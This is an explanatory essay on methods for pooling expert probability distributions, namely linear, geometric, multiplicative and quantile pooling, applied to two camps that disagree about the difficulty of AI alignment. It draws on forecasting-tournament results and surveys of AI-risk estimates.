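Suppose researchers run an experiment and get a result that is more likely the harder alignment is. Each extra level of difficulty makes the result e times as likely, or about 2.7 times, so its likelihood is proportional to e^d, where d is the difficulty. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each camp's curve by this likelihood and rescales it. For camp A, the exponent becomes

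−(d − 3)²/2 + d = −(d − 4)²/2 + 3.5.

Camp A's curve therefore keeps its shape and moves from 3 to 4. The same algebra moves camp B's curve from 7 to 8, with a final constant of 7.5 instead of 3.5. These constants reflect how likely each camp thought the result was, so camp B considered it e^7.5/e^3.5 = e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as camp A did.

If the funder lets the camps update and then takes a linear average, each camp still has half the weight. But if the funder pools first and then applies Bayes' rule to the pool, the weights change. Elkin and Pettigrew present a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa showing that each camp's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence. Camp B gave the evidence 55 times the probability that camp A did, so camp A's weight falls to 1/(1 + 55), or about 2%, and camp B's rises to about 98%.

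| Method | Below 4 | Between 4 and 6 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camps update, then linear pool at 50/50 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Linear pool first, then update the pool | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 2% | 48% | 50% |

The order of pooling and updating makes no difference to the geometric pool because its weights add up to 1. If L is the likelihood, updating multiplies each camp's curve by L, and L^w·L^(1 − w) is simply L. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool with fixed weights has it only if one camp has all the weight, the camps thought the evidence equally likely, or they agree about the outcome once they have the evidence. So for a linear pool, the order matters only for evidence that the camps predicted differently. If today's models would behave equally well in easy and hard worlds, as Anthropic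 warned might happen, their good behaviour doesn't change the weights.

Dietrich and List consider the linear pool's dependence on timing a weakness, because someone who controls information could choose when to release it. In the example, an AI company could raise the hard-world programme's chances from 50% to 96% by publishing the result just after a funder pooled the camps' views instead of just before.

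Elkin and Pettigrew think the change in weights is often right. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one confident that a horse won yesterday and the other that it lost. When a newspaper reports that the horse won, the racegoer who expected this has the better record and deserves more weight on today's race. A funder who keeps the camps at 50/50 after the experiment assumes that the result is no evidence of which camp understands alignment better. That may suit a funder who has promised each camp an equal voice, but a funder who thinks one of the camps is right and doesn't know which should give less weight to the camp that the result surprised. Under the geometric pool, camp A could be surprised by one result after another and still keep half the influence.

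A funder should still be somewhat suspicious of such a large shift. One experiment almost eliminates camp A because camp A was so confident. If it had kept 10% of its probability for camp B's view, its weight would have fallen to about 10% instead of 2%. Experts seldom think hard about the tails of their distributions, so a funder should be slow to dismiss a camp because of them. To apply Raiffa's rule in practice, a funder can ask each camp beforehand how likely it thinks particular experimental results are, then use those answers to adjust the weights once the results are in.

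The same mechanism can make two separate questions correlated. Suppose camp A thinks there is a 30% chance that very powerful AI arrives soon, camp B thinks 70%, and both think the timing is unrelated to difficulty. The linear pool gives a 29% chance that AI arrives soon and difficulty exceeds 6, but multiplying the two pooled probabilities gives only 21%. The figures differ because an early arrival would support camp B's views, including its view of difficulty. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a bookmaker could exploit two bettors who pool linearly but still treat two matters as unrelated. In their example, the two are certain to lose $52.50 on four $1,000 bets. The geometric pool avoids this for two separate quantities, since Koliander and colleagues prove that it keeps them independent if every expert considers them independent.

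No formula can be unaffected by both grouping and the order of updating unless it follows one expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a reply by the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek that a pool isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. This is persuasive for a pool that only summarises a field. But a funder who spends money according to the pool treats it as their own belief, so its inconsistencies lead to inconsistent grants.

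### A grant that both camps would turn down

Suppose the funder can afford only one of two grants. Grant M reduces risk by 1 unit if difficulty is between 4 and 6, and by nothing otherwise. Grant X reduces risk by 0.3 units if difficulty is outside that range. The unit could be any measure of risk.

| Beliefs used | Chance of 4 to 6 | Expected payoff of M | Expected payoff of X |
|---|---|---|---|
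| Camp A | 15.7% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Camp B | 15.7% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Linear pool | 15.7% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Geometric pool | 68.3% | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Both camps would choose X, and so would a funder who used the linear pool. But a funder who used the geometric pool would choose M, against the advice of every expert consulted. Even if X's payoff were 2 instead of 0.3, so that each camp expected X to achieve more than ten times as much as M, M would still score slightly higher under the geometric pool.

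Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar case, in which three effective altruists with the same values but different beliefs want to recommend charities. They would look foolish recommending one charity over another that all three expect to do more good. A linear pool can't lead to this, because the expected payoff under the pool is the average of the payoffs that the individuals expect, so an option that everyone expects to do better also has the higher average. Any other kind of pool will, for some set of beliefs and some pair of options, reverse a preference that everyone shares. Economists call the requirement that a group follow its members' unanimous preference the Pareto principle.

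Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimous preferences shouldn't always count, because people can agree on a ranking for opposite reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour, some because they hope it will end the old way of life and others because they are sure it won't. An international organisation that took their agreement as a reason to build would be relying on arguments that contradict each other.

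Both camps prefer X because they want its payoff and put the chance of getting it at 84%. They may seem to prefer it for opposite reasons, since camp A expects alignment to be easy and camp B expects it to be hard, but neither grant's payoff differs between easy worlds and hard ones. Mongin considers a narrower principle, under which unanimity counts only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values behind their ranking. The camps meet this condition if the funder divides the outcomes into "between 4 and 6" and "anywhere else". Splitting "anywhere else" into easy and hard would make them fail it, even though the split affects neither payoff.

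Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a test that doesn't depend on the description. They apply the Pareto principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each possible result, as everyone does for M and X. Their principle concerns indifference, so the clearest case is a version of X that pays about 0.187, which makes each camp indifferent between the grants. The funder should then be indifferent too, yet under the geometric pool M would be worth 0.68 and X 0.06. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, set a weaker condition. They would count unanimity if some single shared belief could justify everyone's preference, and here either camp's own belief could. The objection that the unanimity is spurious therefore fails in this case.

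Mongin has another objection, which does apply to agreement about probabilities. An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew black will expect that neither ball was white and say even, while someone who drew white will expect theirs to be the only white one and say odd. If both say odd, both drew white, so the total is two and they are both wrong. The observer should reject their unanimous opinion because each of them has only half the evidence.

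Camps A and B could be in the same position. If camp A had evidence against high difficulty, and camp B had separate evidence against low difficulty, their combined evidence would point to the middle. A funder would then have good reason to choose M.

### Do the camps share their evidence?

When experts do have separate evidence, even the geometric pool uses too little of it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the pool gives the beliefs of an imaginary expert whose evidence is only as strong as the average expert's. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, one person sees a coin land heads 20 times in 100 tosses, and another sees 80 heads in 200 different tosses. If they started with the same beliefs, the equally weighted geometric pool of their conclusions is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 150 tosses, even though together they have seen 100 heads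 in 300.

Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the distributions in such cases instead of averaging them. For two camps that started from the same distribution p(x), before either got its private evidence, the formula is

M(x) = c·a(x)·b(x)/p(x).

The multiplicative pool can be more confident than any of the experts. If two people began at 50% and separate evidence took each of them to 90%, their odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. Dividing by p(x) stops the funder from counting the common starting point twice, so if both had started at 90% and learned nothing since, the pool would stay at 90%. For camps A and B, starting from a nearly flat distribution, the multiplicative pool is a normal curve centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts 84% of the probability in the middle range.

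But camps with separate and accurate evidence would rarely end up so far apart. Two independent, unbiased estimates with standard deviations of 1 differ by 4 or more only about once in 200 times. A funder who saw such a gap should suspect that at least one camp was overconfident, or that the camps were interpreting much the same evidence differently. Leike and Hubinger, for example, seem to disagree mainly about how to interpret evidence they share.

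When experts share all their evidence, Dietrich and List favour the geometric pool and think the linear pool is defensible only as a fair procedure. Their case depends largely on external Bayesianity, so it is weak for a funder who thinks evidence should sometimes discredit a camp. Shared evidence also removes the best reason for choosing M. The observer in the urn example could overrule two people because each lacked something the other knew. If both camps have seen all the evidence and both consider the middle unlikely, there is no hidden evidence in its favour, and the grant example counts fully against the geometric pool.

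Most real groups are somewhere between these extremes. Employees of AI companies have seen tests of unreleased models that outsiders have not. Many other experts form their opinions from the same published papers, so a funder who multiplied their distributions would count those papers once for each reader. Dietrich and List say that partly shared evidence calls for a more complicated formula than any of these. A simpler approach is to have the experts exchange evidence before anyone pools their opinions. If some evidence is confidential, exchanging probabilities can help. Once the two people in Mongin's urn example hear each other's answers, each can work out that the other drew white, and both switch to the right answer.

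### Experts who also disagree about values

Experts' recommendations to funders often mix what the experts believe with what they want, and combining both is harder than pooling beliefs alone. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered rules that base a group's beliefs only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also required the group to keep any belief that all its members share and to prefer any option that all its members prefer (the Pareto principle). They proved that a rule can meet all these conditions only if the group always adopts the same member's probabilities.

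Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so both want to fight if each is at least 85% sure of winning. But if a group averages their beliefs and values equally, each has a 50% chance of winning, and either man's death has an average value of −2. The group would therefore call off a duel that both its members want. Restricting the Pareto principle to options whose probabilities all members agree on removes the conflict. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs must then be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, and its values a linear combination of their values.

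Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to update as a Bayesian would, and derives a different rule in which values still combine linearly but beliefs combine geometrically. The choice between the two rules is again between respecting agreement and getting the same result whether experts update before or after their beliefs are pooled.

A funder can avoid much of this by asking experts for probabilities instead of recommendations and applying its own values to them. Like the three effective altruists, it then has many beliefs but one set of values to work with, so a linear pool fully satisfies the Pareto principle. If the funder asked only for rankings of grants, it couldn't tell whether two experts agreed because they held similar beliefs or despite holding different ones.

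### What counts as a good forecast

A funder can also choose a pool by deciding how to score it. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really think. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that each such rule has its own matching pool. The quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, matches the linear pool. The logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, matches the geometric pool.

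*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes the matching pool as the forecast with the largest guaranteed gain over trusting an expert at random. For example, camp A gives a 0.1% chance that difficulty exceeds 6, and camp B gives 84.1%. Under the quadratic rule, picking a camp by coin toss has an expected penalty of 0.51 if difficulty does exceed 6 and 0.35 if it doesn't. Reporting the linear pool's 42% lowers these penalties to 0.33 and 0.18. The reduction is about 0.18 either way, and no other forecast guarantees a larger one. Under the logarithmic rule, the geometric average of the odds has the largest guaranteed gain, and it gives a forecast of 8%.

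The logarithmic rule seems to fit a funder who divides money in proportion to probability, since that heuristic assumes logarithmic returns. Pooling the three ranges geometrically gives a split of 15% for easy, 70% for middle and 15% for hard. Whichever range is correct, the useful programme then gets about 4.5 times the geometric average of what the two camps would have given it. The linear split of 42%, 16% and 42% gives it 12.5 times that average if alignment is easy or hard, but only the average itself if the difficulty is in the middle range.

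The guarantee favours the geometric pool only because it gives every outcome equal weight, however improbable. Each camp thinks the middle has a 16% chance, so each expects the linear split to do better. Elkin and Pettigrew show more generally that if a group adopts anything other than a linear pool, there is another forecast that every member expects to be more accurate, under both quadratic and logarithmic scoring. A funder has some reason to pool geometrically if it wants protection against the worst case, but not if it wants the results that the experts themselves expect to be best.

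Using the linear pool can conflict with deferring to individual experts. Suppose a funder with no opinion would adopt either camp's probability after hearing from that camp alone, and would average the two after hearing from both. Elkin and Pettigrew report that if the camps might disagree, no coherent set of initial beliefs would lead a Bayesian to respond in all three ways. They know of no simple replacement, since a wide range of other pools have the same problem.

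### Where the weights come from

Dietrich and List distinguish procedural from epistemic grounds for choosing weights. The procedural aim is to represent the group fairly, which suggests equal weights. On epistemic grounds, people who are more likely to be right should get more weight. Funders usually prefer epistemic grounds because they are trying to reduce a risk rather than represent a profession.

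Equal weights can also have an epistemic basis. Elkin and Pettigrew describe the philosopher Adam Elga's view that if you thought beforehand that two people were equally likely to judge a question correctly, their disagreement alone gives you no reason to favour either. Other philosophers answer that the content of an opinion can be evidence about the person who holds it. For example, a colleague who insists that 2 + 2 is not 4 has shown that they are a worse judge of that question than you are. It can even make sense to give one person all the weight. If everyone started with the same beliefs, and the head of an intelligence agency has read every report the other officers have read and others too, the officers' opinions add nothing.

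A funder also has to choose whether to assign weights to people or to camps. If camp A had 80 members and camp B had 20, weighting people equally would give camp A 80% of the total weight. That makes sense if each member reached a conclusion separately. If the members of each camp mostly repeat the same few arguments, camp A's extra 60 people add little evidence, and weights nearer to 50/50 would be more reasonable. In a linear pool, a camp's weight can be read as the probability that the camp is right, but in a geometric pool it is only the number that multiplies the camp's log density. Where experts have a relevant forecasting record, the funder can also use it to set weights.

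### Keeping both distributions

A funder can also keep a set of probability distributions instead of pooling them, and look for grants that do well across the set. This approach is known as imprecise probability, and Elkin and Pettigrew consider two versions of it. The first keeps only the experts' own distributions, and the second adds every linear pool of them. The first version meets every condition on their main list. Its result doesn't depend on grouping, is the same whether experts update before or after pooling, and never makes unrelated questions related.

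The funder then needs a rule for choosing grants without a single probability. Maximality eliminates a grant only if one other grant has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Maximin, a more cautious rule, picks the grant whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Both rules select X over M. If each of the three programmes has a payoff of 1 in its own range and the funder must choose one, maximality eliminates none of them. Maximin selects the middle programme, because its expected payoff is 0.16 whichever camp is right, whereas each of the others could have an expected payoff close to zero.

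The answer changes if the funder can divide its money. If payoffs are proportional to spending, putting half into the easy-world programme and half into the hard-world one has an expected payoff of 0.42 by either camp's beliefs. That beats the middle programme under both rules, and the funder doesn't have to decide how likely either camp is to be right.

The method has drawbacks. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that one expert with absurd views can stretch the set from almost 0% to almost 100%, and that there is no settled way to give such a person less weight. The set also changes slowly in response to evidence about who is right. Camp B thought the experiment's result 55 times as likely as camp A did, yet the set still contains both camps' distributions, now centred at 4 and 8, with no record that camp A did badly. Keeping a set doesn't resolve disagreements over values either. *Reservation of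 Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even if everyone starts with the same set of probabilities, a variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting people's different tastes.

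## Which averages have forecast best, and does that record apply here?

Forecasters have tested averaging formulas on thousands of questions whose answers later became known. On yes-or-no questions, the geometric mean of odds has scored slightly better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities in some tests and about the same in others. Giving more weight to better or more recent forecasts has often mattered more than the choice of average. But most of these tests involved many forecasters and clear questions that resolved within months or a few years. The dispute over alignment differs in several ways.

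### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Most tests use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Much of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes its design. Teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about political events between a month and a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

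*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a power. A power above 1 pushes the result away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. *Aggregating forecasts*, a short review by the researcher Jaime Sevilla, reports that this formula had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean, the median and two more elaborate pools. The best power was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921, a range wide enough to turn a geometric mean of 3 to 1, or 75%, into anything from 78% to 99%. The formula scored best even though the forecasts didn't follow the statistical pattern it assumes.

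Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have separate evidence, because it can give the same answer as multiplying their odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example in which one AI model has an image, another has its accompanying text, and each moves from 50% to 80%. Both averages stay at 80%, but raising the average odds of 4 to 1 to the power 2 gives 16 to 1, or 94%, which is right if their evidence is independent. If both models had the same evidence, the right power would be 1. If their evidence were independent but each had reported three times the log odds its evidence justified, the right power would be 2/3, which moves the average back towards 50%.

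Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, partly because of the 2014 results and partly because it gives the same answer whether experts update before or after pooling. Sevilla scored several formulas on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The table shows each formula's Brier score, with and without extra weight for recent forecasts.

| Formula | Equal weights | More weight for recent forecasts |
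|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean improved the score by 0.006 to 0.008. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved it by about twice as much. Extremizing both averages almost eliminated the difference between them. This suggests that the geometric mean did better mainly because its more extreme averages offset the group's underconfidence, not because multiplying is a better way to combine opinions.

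The extremized scores slightly overstate how well extremizing works, because Sevilla chose the powers after seeing the outcomes. Metaculus forecasters were also much more underconfident before 2020 than afterwards, so a power that suits old questions may be too high for new ones. Neyman and Roughgarden instead derived a power from theory, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. Their power approaches about 1.7 for large groups and scored 0.111 on the Metaculus questions, as good as the power chosen in hindsight.

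Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with AI forecasters in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They took forecasts from ForecastBench, which has collected AI predictions of real events since 2024, and sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. Within each group they paired forecasters that were weaker than the group's best, making 1,121 pairs, and compared each pair's combined forecast with the best forecaster's.

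| Formula | Pairs at least as good as the group's best | Pairs within 5% of the best score | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Arithmetic, with learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Geometric, with learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, neither average has a clear advantage. Learning the weights from half of the questions improved forecasts on the other half far more than the choice of average did, especially for the arithmetic average. But the learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. The main test also split related questions at random between the two halves, which may have made the learned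 weights look better than they would on wholly new questions.

The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are hard to tell apart partly because they give similar answers when forecasts are moderate. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, they give 55% and 57%. Tammet and colleagues prove that for any two forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%, both averages fall on the same side of 50%, so they get the same score on a test that only counts how often each falls on the correct side.

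Camps A and B disagree much more sharply about the hard-world programme, which is why its chance of paying off is 42% under one average and 8% under the other. A funder would treat those two figures very differently. Tournament questions whose reasonable answers lie between 10% and 90% provide little evidence about which average works better when experts disagree this sharply.

### Why a linear pool of good forecasts is too wide

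A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For a whole distribution, calibration means that outcomes fall below the forecaster's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below the median half the time, and so on. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that any linear pool of two different calibrated distributions is uncalibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved the same for yes-or-no forecasts in 2010. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) generalises both results and shows that the pool is always too wide.

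Their proof uses the percentile at which each outcome lands in a forecast. If the forecaster is calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to land at any percentile, so over many questions these percentiles, written as numbers from 0 to 1, have a variance of 1/12. The linear pool averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to everything below the outcome. The outcome's percentile in the pool, Z, is therefore the average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts:

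Z = w·Z₁ + (1 − w)·Z₂.

An average of two quantities with the same variance varies less than either of them unless they always move together. If the forecasts differ, Z₁ and Z₂ don't always move together, so the variance of Z is below 1/12. Outcomes then land near the middle of the pooled distribution too often, which means the distribution is too wide.

Suppose, for example, that two experts start with almost no idea of a quantity, and each then makes an independent measurement with a standard error of 1. Each is calibrated and reports a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The linear pool has a standard deviation of about 1.2 on average, because the chance difference between the measurements widens it. The geometric pool has a standard deviation of 1. Both are too wide, since the average of the two measurements has a standard error of only 0.7. Multiplying the distributions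 gives the right width.

Weather forecasters have found linear pools too wide in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan describe a remedy that narrows or widens each forecast around its own median before averaging. In one set of weather forecasts, the best multiplier for the widths ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. Narrowing each camp's forecast this way wouldn't merge the peaks of camps A and B, and it would deepen the valley between them. A multiplier of 0.65 would reduce their pool's standard deviation only from 2.24 to 2.10, because most of the spread comes from the distance between the camps.

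The theorem assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. If they are too narrow, as they often are, the linear pool's extra width can help, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have been so successful. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) restates the theorem but notes that linear pools are still widely used in econometrics.

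Epidemic forecasters often average quantiles instead of probabilities. The combined median is the average of the models' medians, the combined 90th percentile is the average of their 90th percentiles, and so on. For camps A and B, the medians of 3 and 7 average to 5, and the 90th percentiles of 4.3 and 8.3 average to 6.3. The result is a normal curve centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 1, which is the same curve the geometric pool gives.

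Averaging quantiles and geometric pooling give different results for other distributions. If camp B's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, averaging quantiles would still centre the result on 5, but the geometric pool would centre it on 3.8. Averaging quantiles also gives a single peak when the beliefs have heavy tails. If both camps have Cauchy beliefs with a scale of 1, the peak is at 5 and the chance of difficulty between 4 and 6 is 50%, compared with 21% under the geometric pool. Averaging quantiles removes the distance between the camps as if it were an error. This is reasonable for several noisy estimates of the same epidemic curve, but not when the models predict different epidemics and only one can be right.

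### Weighting experts by their record

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. They get more weight if the truth falls inside their stated ranges as often as it should, and if those ranges are narrow. Critics point out that the weighted pool will naturally do well on the questions used to set the weights, so it should be tested on others. Experts who do well on those initial questions may also not do well on the one the organisers want answered.

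Weights can also be based on how accurate past forecasts were. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, identified highly skilled "superforecasters" using questions that resolved within weeks or months. Weather forecasters, who also get a steady supply of results, estimate weights by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

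Alignment experts could build a track record by forecasting the results of near-term AI research, and a funder could use it to give less weight to people who are generally careless with probabilities. The record would be less useful for judging which camp is right about alignment's difficulty if the camps expect the same results from current models.

Long-range forecasts take decades to score even when the questions are clear. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Researchers asked the questions in 1988 and 1997 but could not score all of them until 2022.

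Forecasts of alignment difficulty may never be scoreable in this way. If developers succeed with techniques from level 8, that would show that the difficulty was no higher than 8, but not that techniques from level 4 would have failed. Failure with techniques from level 4 would show that the difficulty was above 4, but only if people had applied them properly. If alignment fails badly enough, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

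### How much of this record applies to the two camps?

Averaging works well in tournaments largely because it reduces forecasters' random errors. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, divides the gains from several methods into less bias, less noise and better use of information, and finds that simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. If camps A and B were noisy estimates of the same number, the truth would probably be near 5, and a single peak would be right. But the gap between them is too wide to blame on chance, so rival theories or overconfidence more likely explain it.

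If the camps had separate evidence, that would also favour a single peak. Extremizing their geometric pool with a power of 2 gives the same curve as the multiplicative pool, so extremizing this way suits camps with separate evidence but not camps that have read the same papers.

When experts disagree about which theory is right, there is reason to keep both peaks in the pooled distribution. The linear pool, which is the arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions, fits this case because it gives each distribution some chance of being the right one. Tammet and colleagues show that the arithmetic mean is correct in such cases. Sevilla usually prefers the geometric mean but makes an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

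Suppose exactly one of camps A and B has the right theory, with equal probability. The linear pool is then perfectly calibrated. The theorem about excess width doesn't apply, because each camp's own forecast is wrong half the time and so is uncalibrated. The geometric pool would be badly overconfident. Its central 95% range, about 3.0 to 7.0, would contain the truth only 48% of the time.

A funder who doesn't know whether the camps have rival theories or separate evidence can give each possibility a probability and average the results linearly. The middle programme's chance of paying off is 16% if the camps have rival theories and one of them is right, and 84% if they have independent evidence that should be multiplied. A funder who is 80% sure that the camps have rival theories would therefore put the chance at 29%.

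Overconfidence is a reason to widen the distribution, but not necessarily to keep two peaks. If both camps' standard deviations should be 2 instead of 1, their linear pool has a flat top. The middle programme's chance then rises from 16% to 24%, still far below the 68% from the geometric pool. The case for funding both the easy-world and hard-world programmes therefore doesn't depend on the pool having two peaks.

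The largest gains in the tests came from learning the weights or the extremizing power from results. A funder can't do that here because there is no scoreable answer. This doesn't favour either shape, but it means the funder has to set the weights and the power by judgement. A modest difference in past accuracy on other subjects would be weak grounds for giving one camp nearly all the weight.

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* found that pooled forecasts improve when the formula accounts for contrarian minorities, which it detects from a lopsided distribution of answers. This is a reason to examine outliers before discarding them. It doesn't show that funders should keep camps separate, because the method still produces a single probability for each question.

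A funder can average geometrically within each camp of experts and then linearly across camps, which removes noise within each camp but keeps the disagreement between them. Suppose camp A has two members, centred at 2.5 and 3.5 with standard deviations of 1, who share a theory and differ only through noise. Their geometric average is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A linear average would widen the standard deviation to 1.1 by counting the noise as real uncertainty. The funder can build camp B's curve in the same way and then average the two camps' curves linearly. The result depends on how the funder divides the experts into camps, because putting everyone in one group and averaging geometrically would again produce a single peak in the middle.

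## Do experts' actual answers about AI risk form two groups?

Surveys of AI experts do not yet show whether beliefs about alignment difficulty form two groups. In most surveys, each expert gives a single probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often called P(doom). These probabilities range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Answers formed two clearly separate groups when researchers deliberately recruited people who disagreed, but a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found one main cluster and a long tail of higher answers. Even if answers form two groups, the experts may be disagreeing about something other than alignment difficulty.

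### What one probability leaves out

There is no standard method for working out P(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. Each person makes their own judgement about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well governments will cope and what might go wrong. For an expert who reasons consistently, the answer is a sum over the levels of difficulty:

P(catastrophe) = sum of P(level) × P(catastrophe at that level).

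The first factor is the belief distribution a funder wants. The second depends on things like how much companies compete and how much effort they put into safety. A funder cannot separate the two using a survey that records only the total.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a catastrophe happens if and only if alignment is too hard for developers to solve in time. Four experts might then answer as follows.

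| Expert | Belief about difficulty | Highest level developers will manage | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | camp A's, centred at 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | camp B's, centred at 7 | 7 | 50% |
| 3 | camp B's, centred at 7 | 6 | 84% |
| 4 | camp B's, centred at 7 | 8 | 16% |

Experts 1 and 2 give the same answer even though they disagree completely about how difficult alignment is. Experts 3 and 4 agree completely about the difficulty but give very different answers.

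A histogram of P(doom) answers counts how many people chose each probability, while a pooled belief distribution shows how much probability the group gives to each level of difficulty. Averaging the P(doom) answers by either method produces a single number, which has no peaks.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the round of May and June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

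The fivefold difference shows how much an answer can depend on timing. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a large one, which is a political question. The article gives medians, which can't show whether the answers form groups. A median of 10% could come from experts who nearly all say 10%, or from two groups, one well above 10% and one well below.

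An earlier paper on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If two equally weighted normal camps produced an equal split, their centres would be two standard deviations apart, the boundary between one peak and two. Camps A and B are much more divided, since disagreement makes up four fifths of their pooled variance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the panel's figure covers all its questions about AI, and the pool would have one peak if the disagreement were spread evenly among the experts instead of dividing them into two blocks.

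The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, reports individual answers in the most detail. Its 59 respondents, who were about to attend a meeting of leaders in the field, answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. The organisers also describe a second cluster at 50% and above, and nine people answered 70% or more.

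The second cluster is weak evidence of a second camp. In a sample this small, a bump at 50% may just reflect a preference for round numbers. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent thought most of the risk of full extinction came from events such as nuclear war.

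The choice of average hardly matters within this group. The arithmetic mean of the answers is 34%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 31% if each quarter of the respondents is spread evenly between the published quartiles. An exact figure for the geometric mean would require the individual answers.

The choice of pooling method matters much more when the sample includes sceptics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If each group gets equal weight, the arithmetic mean is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The study set up these two groups deliberately, so it shows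 how far apart informed people can be but doesn't measure how common each view is.

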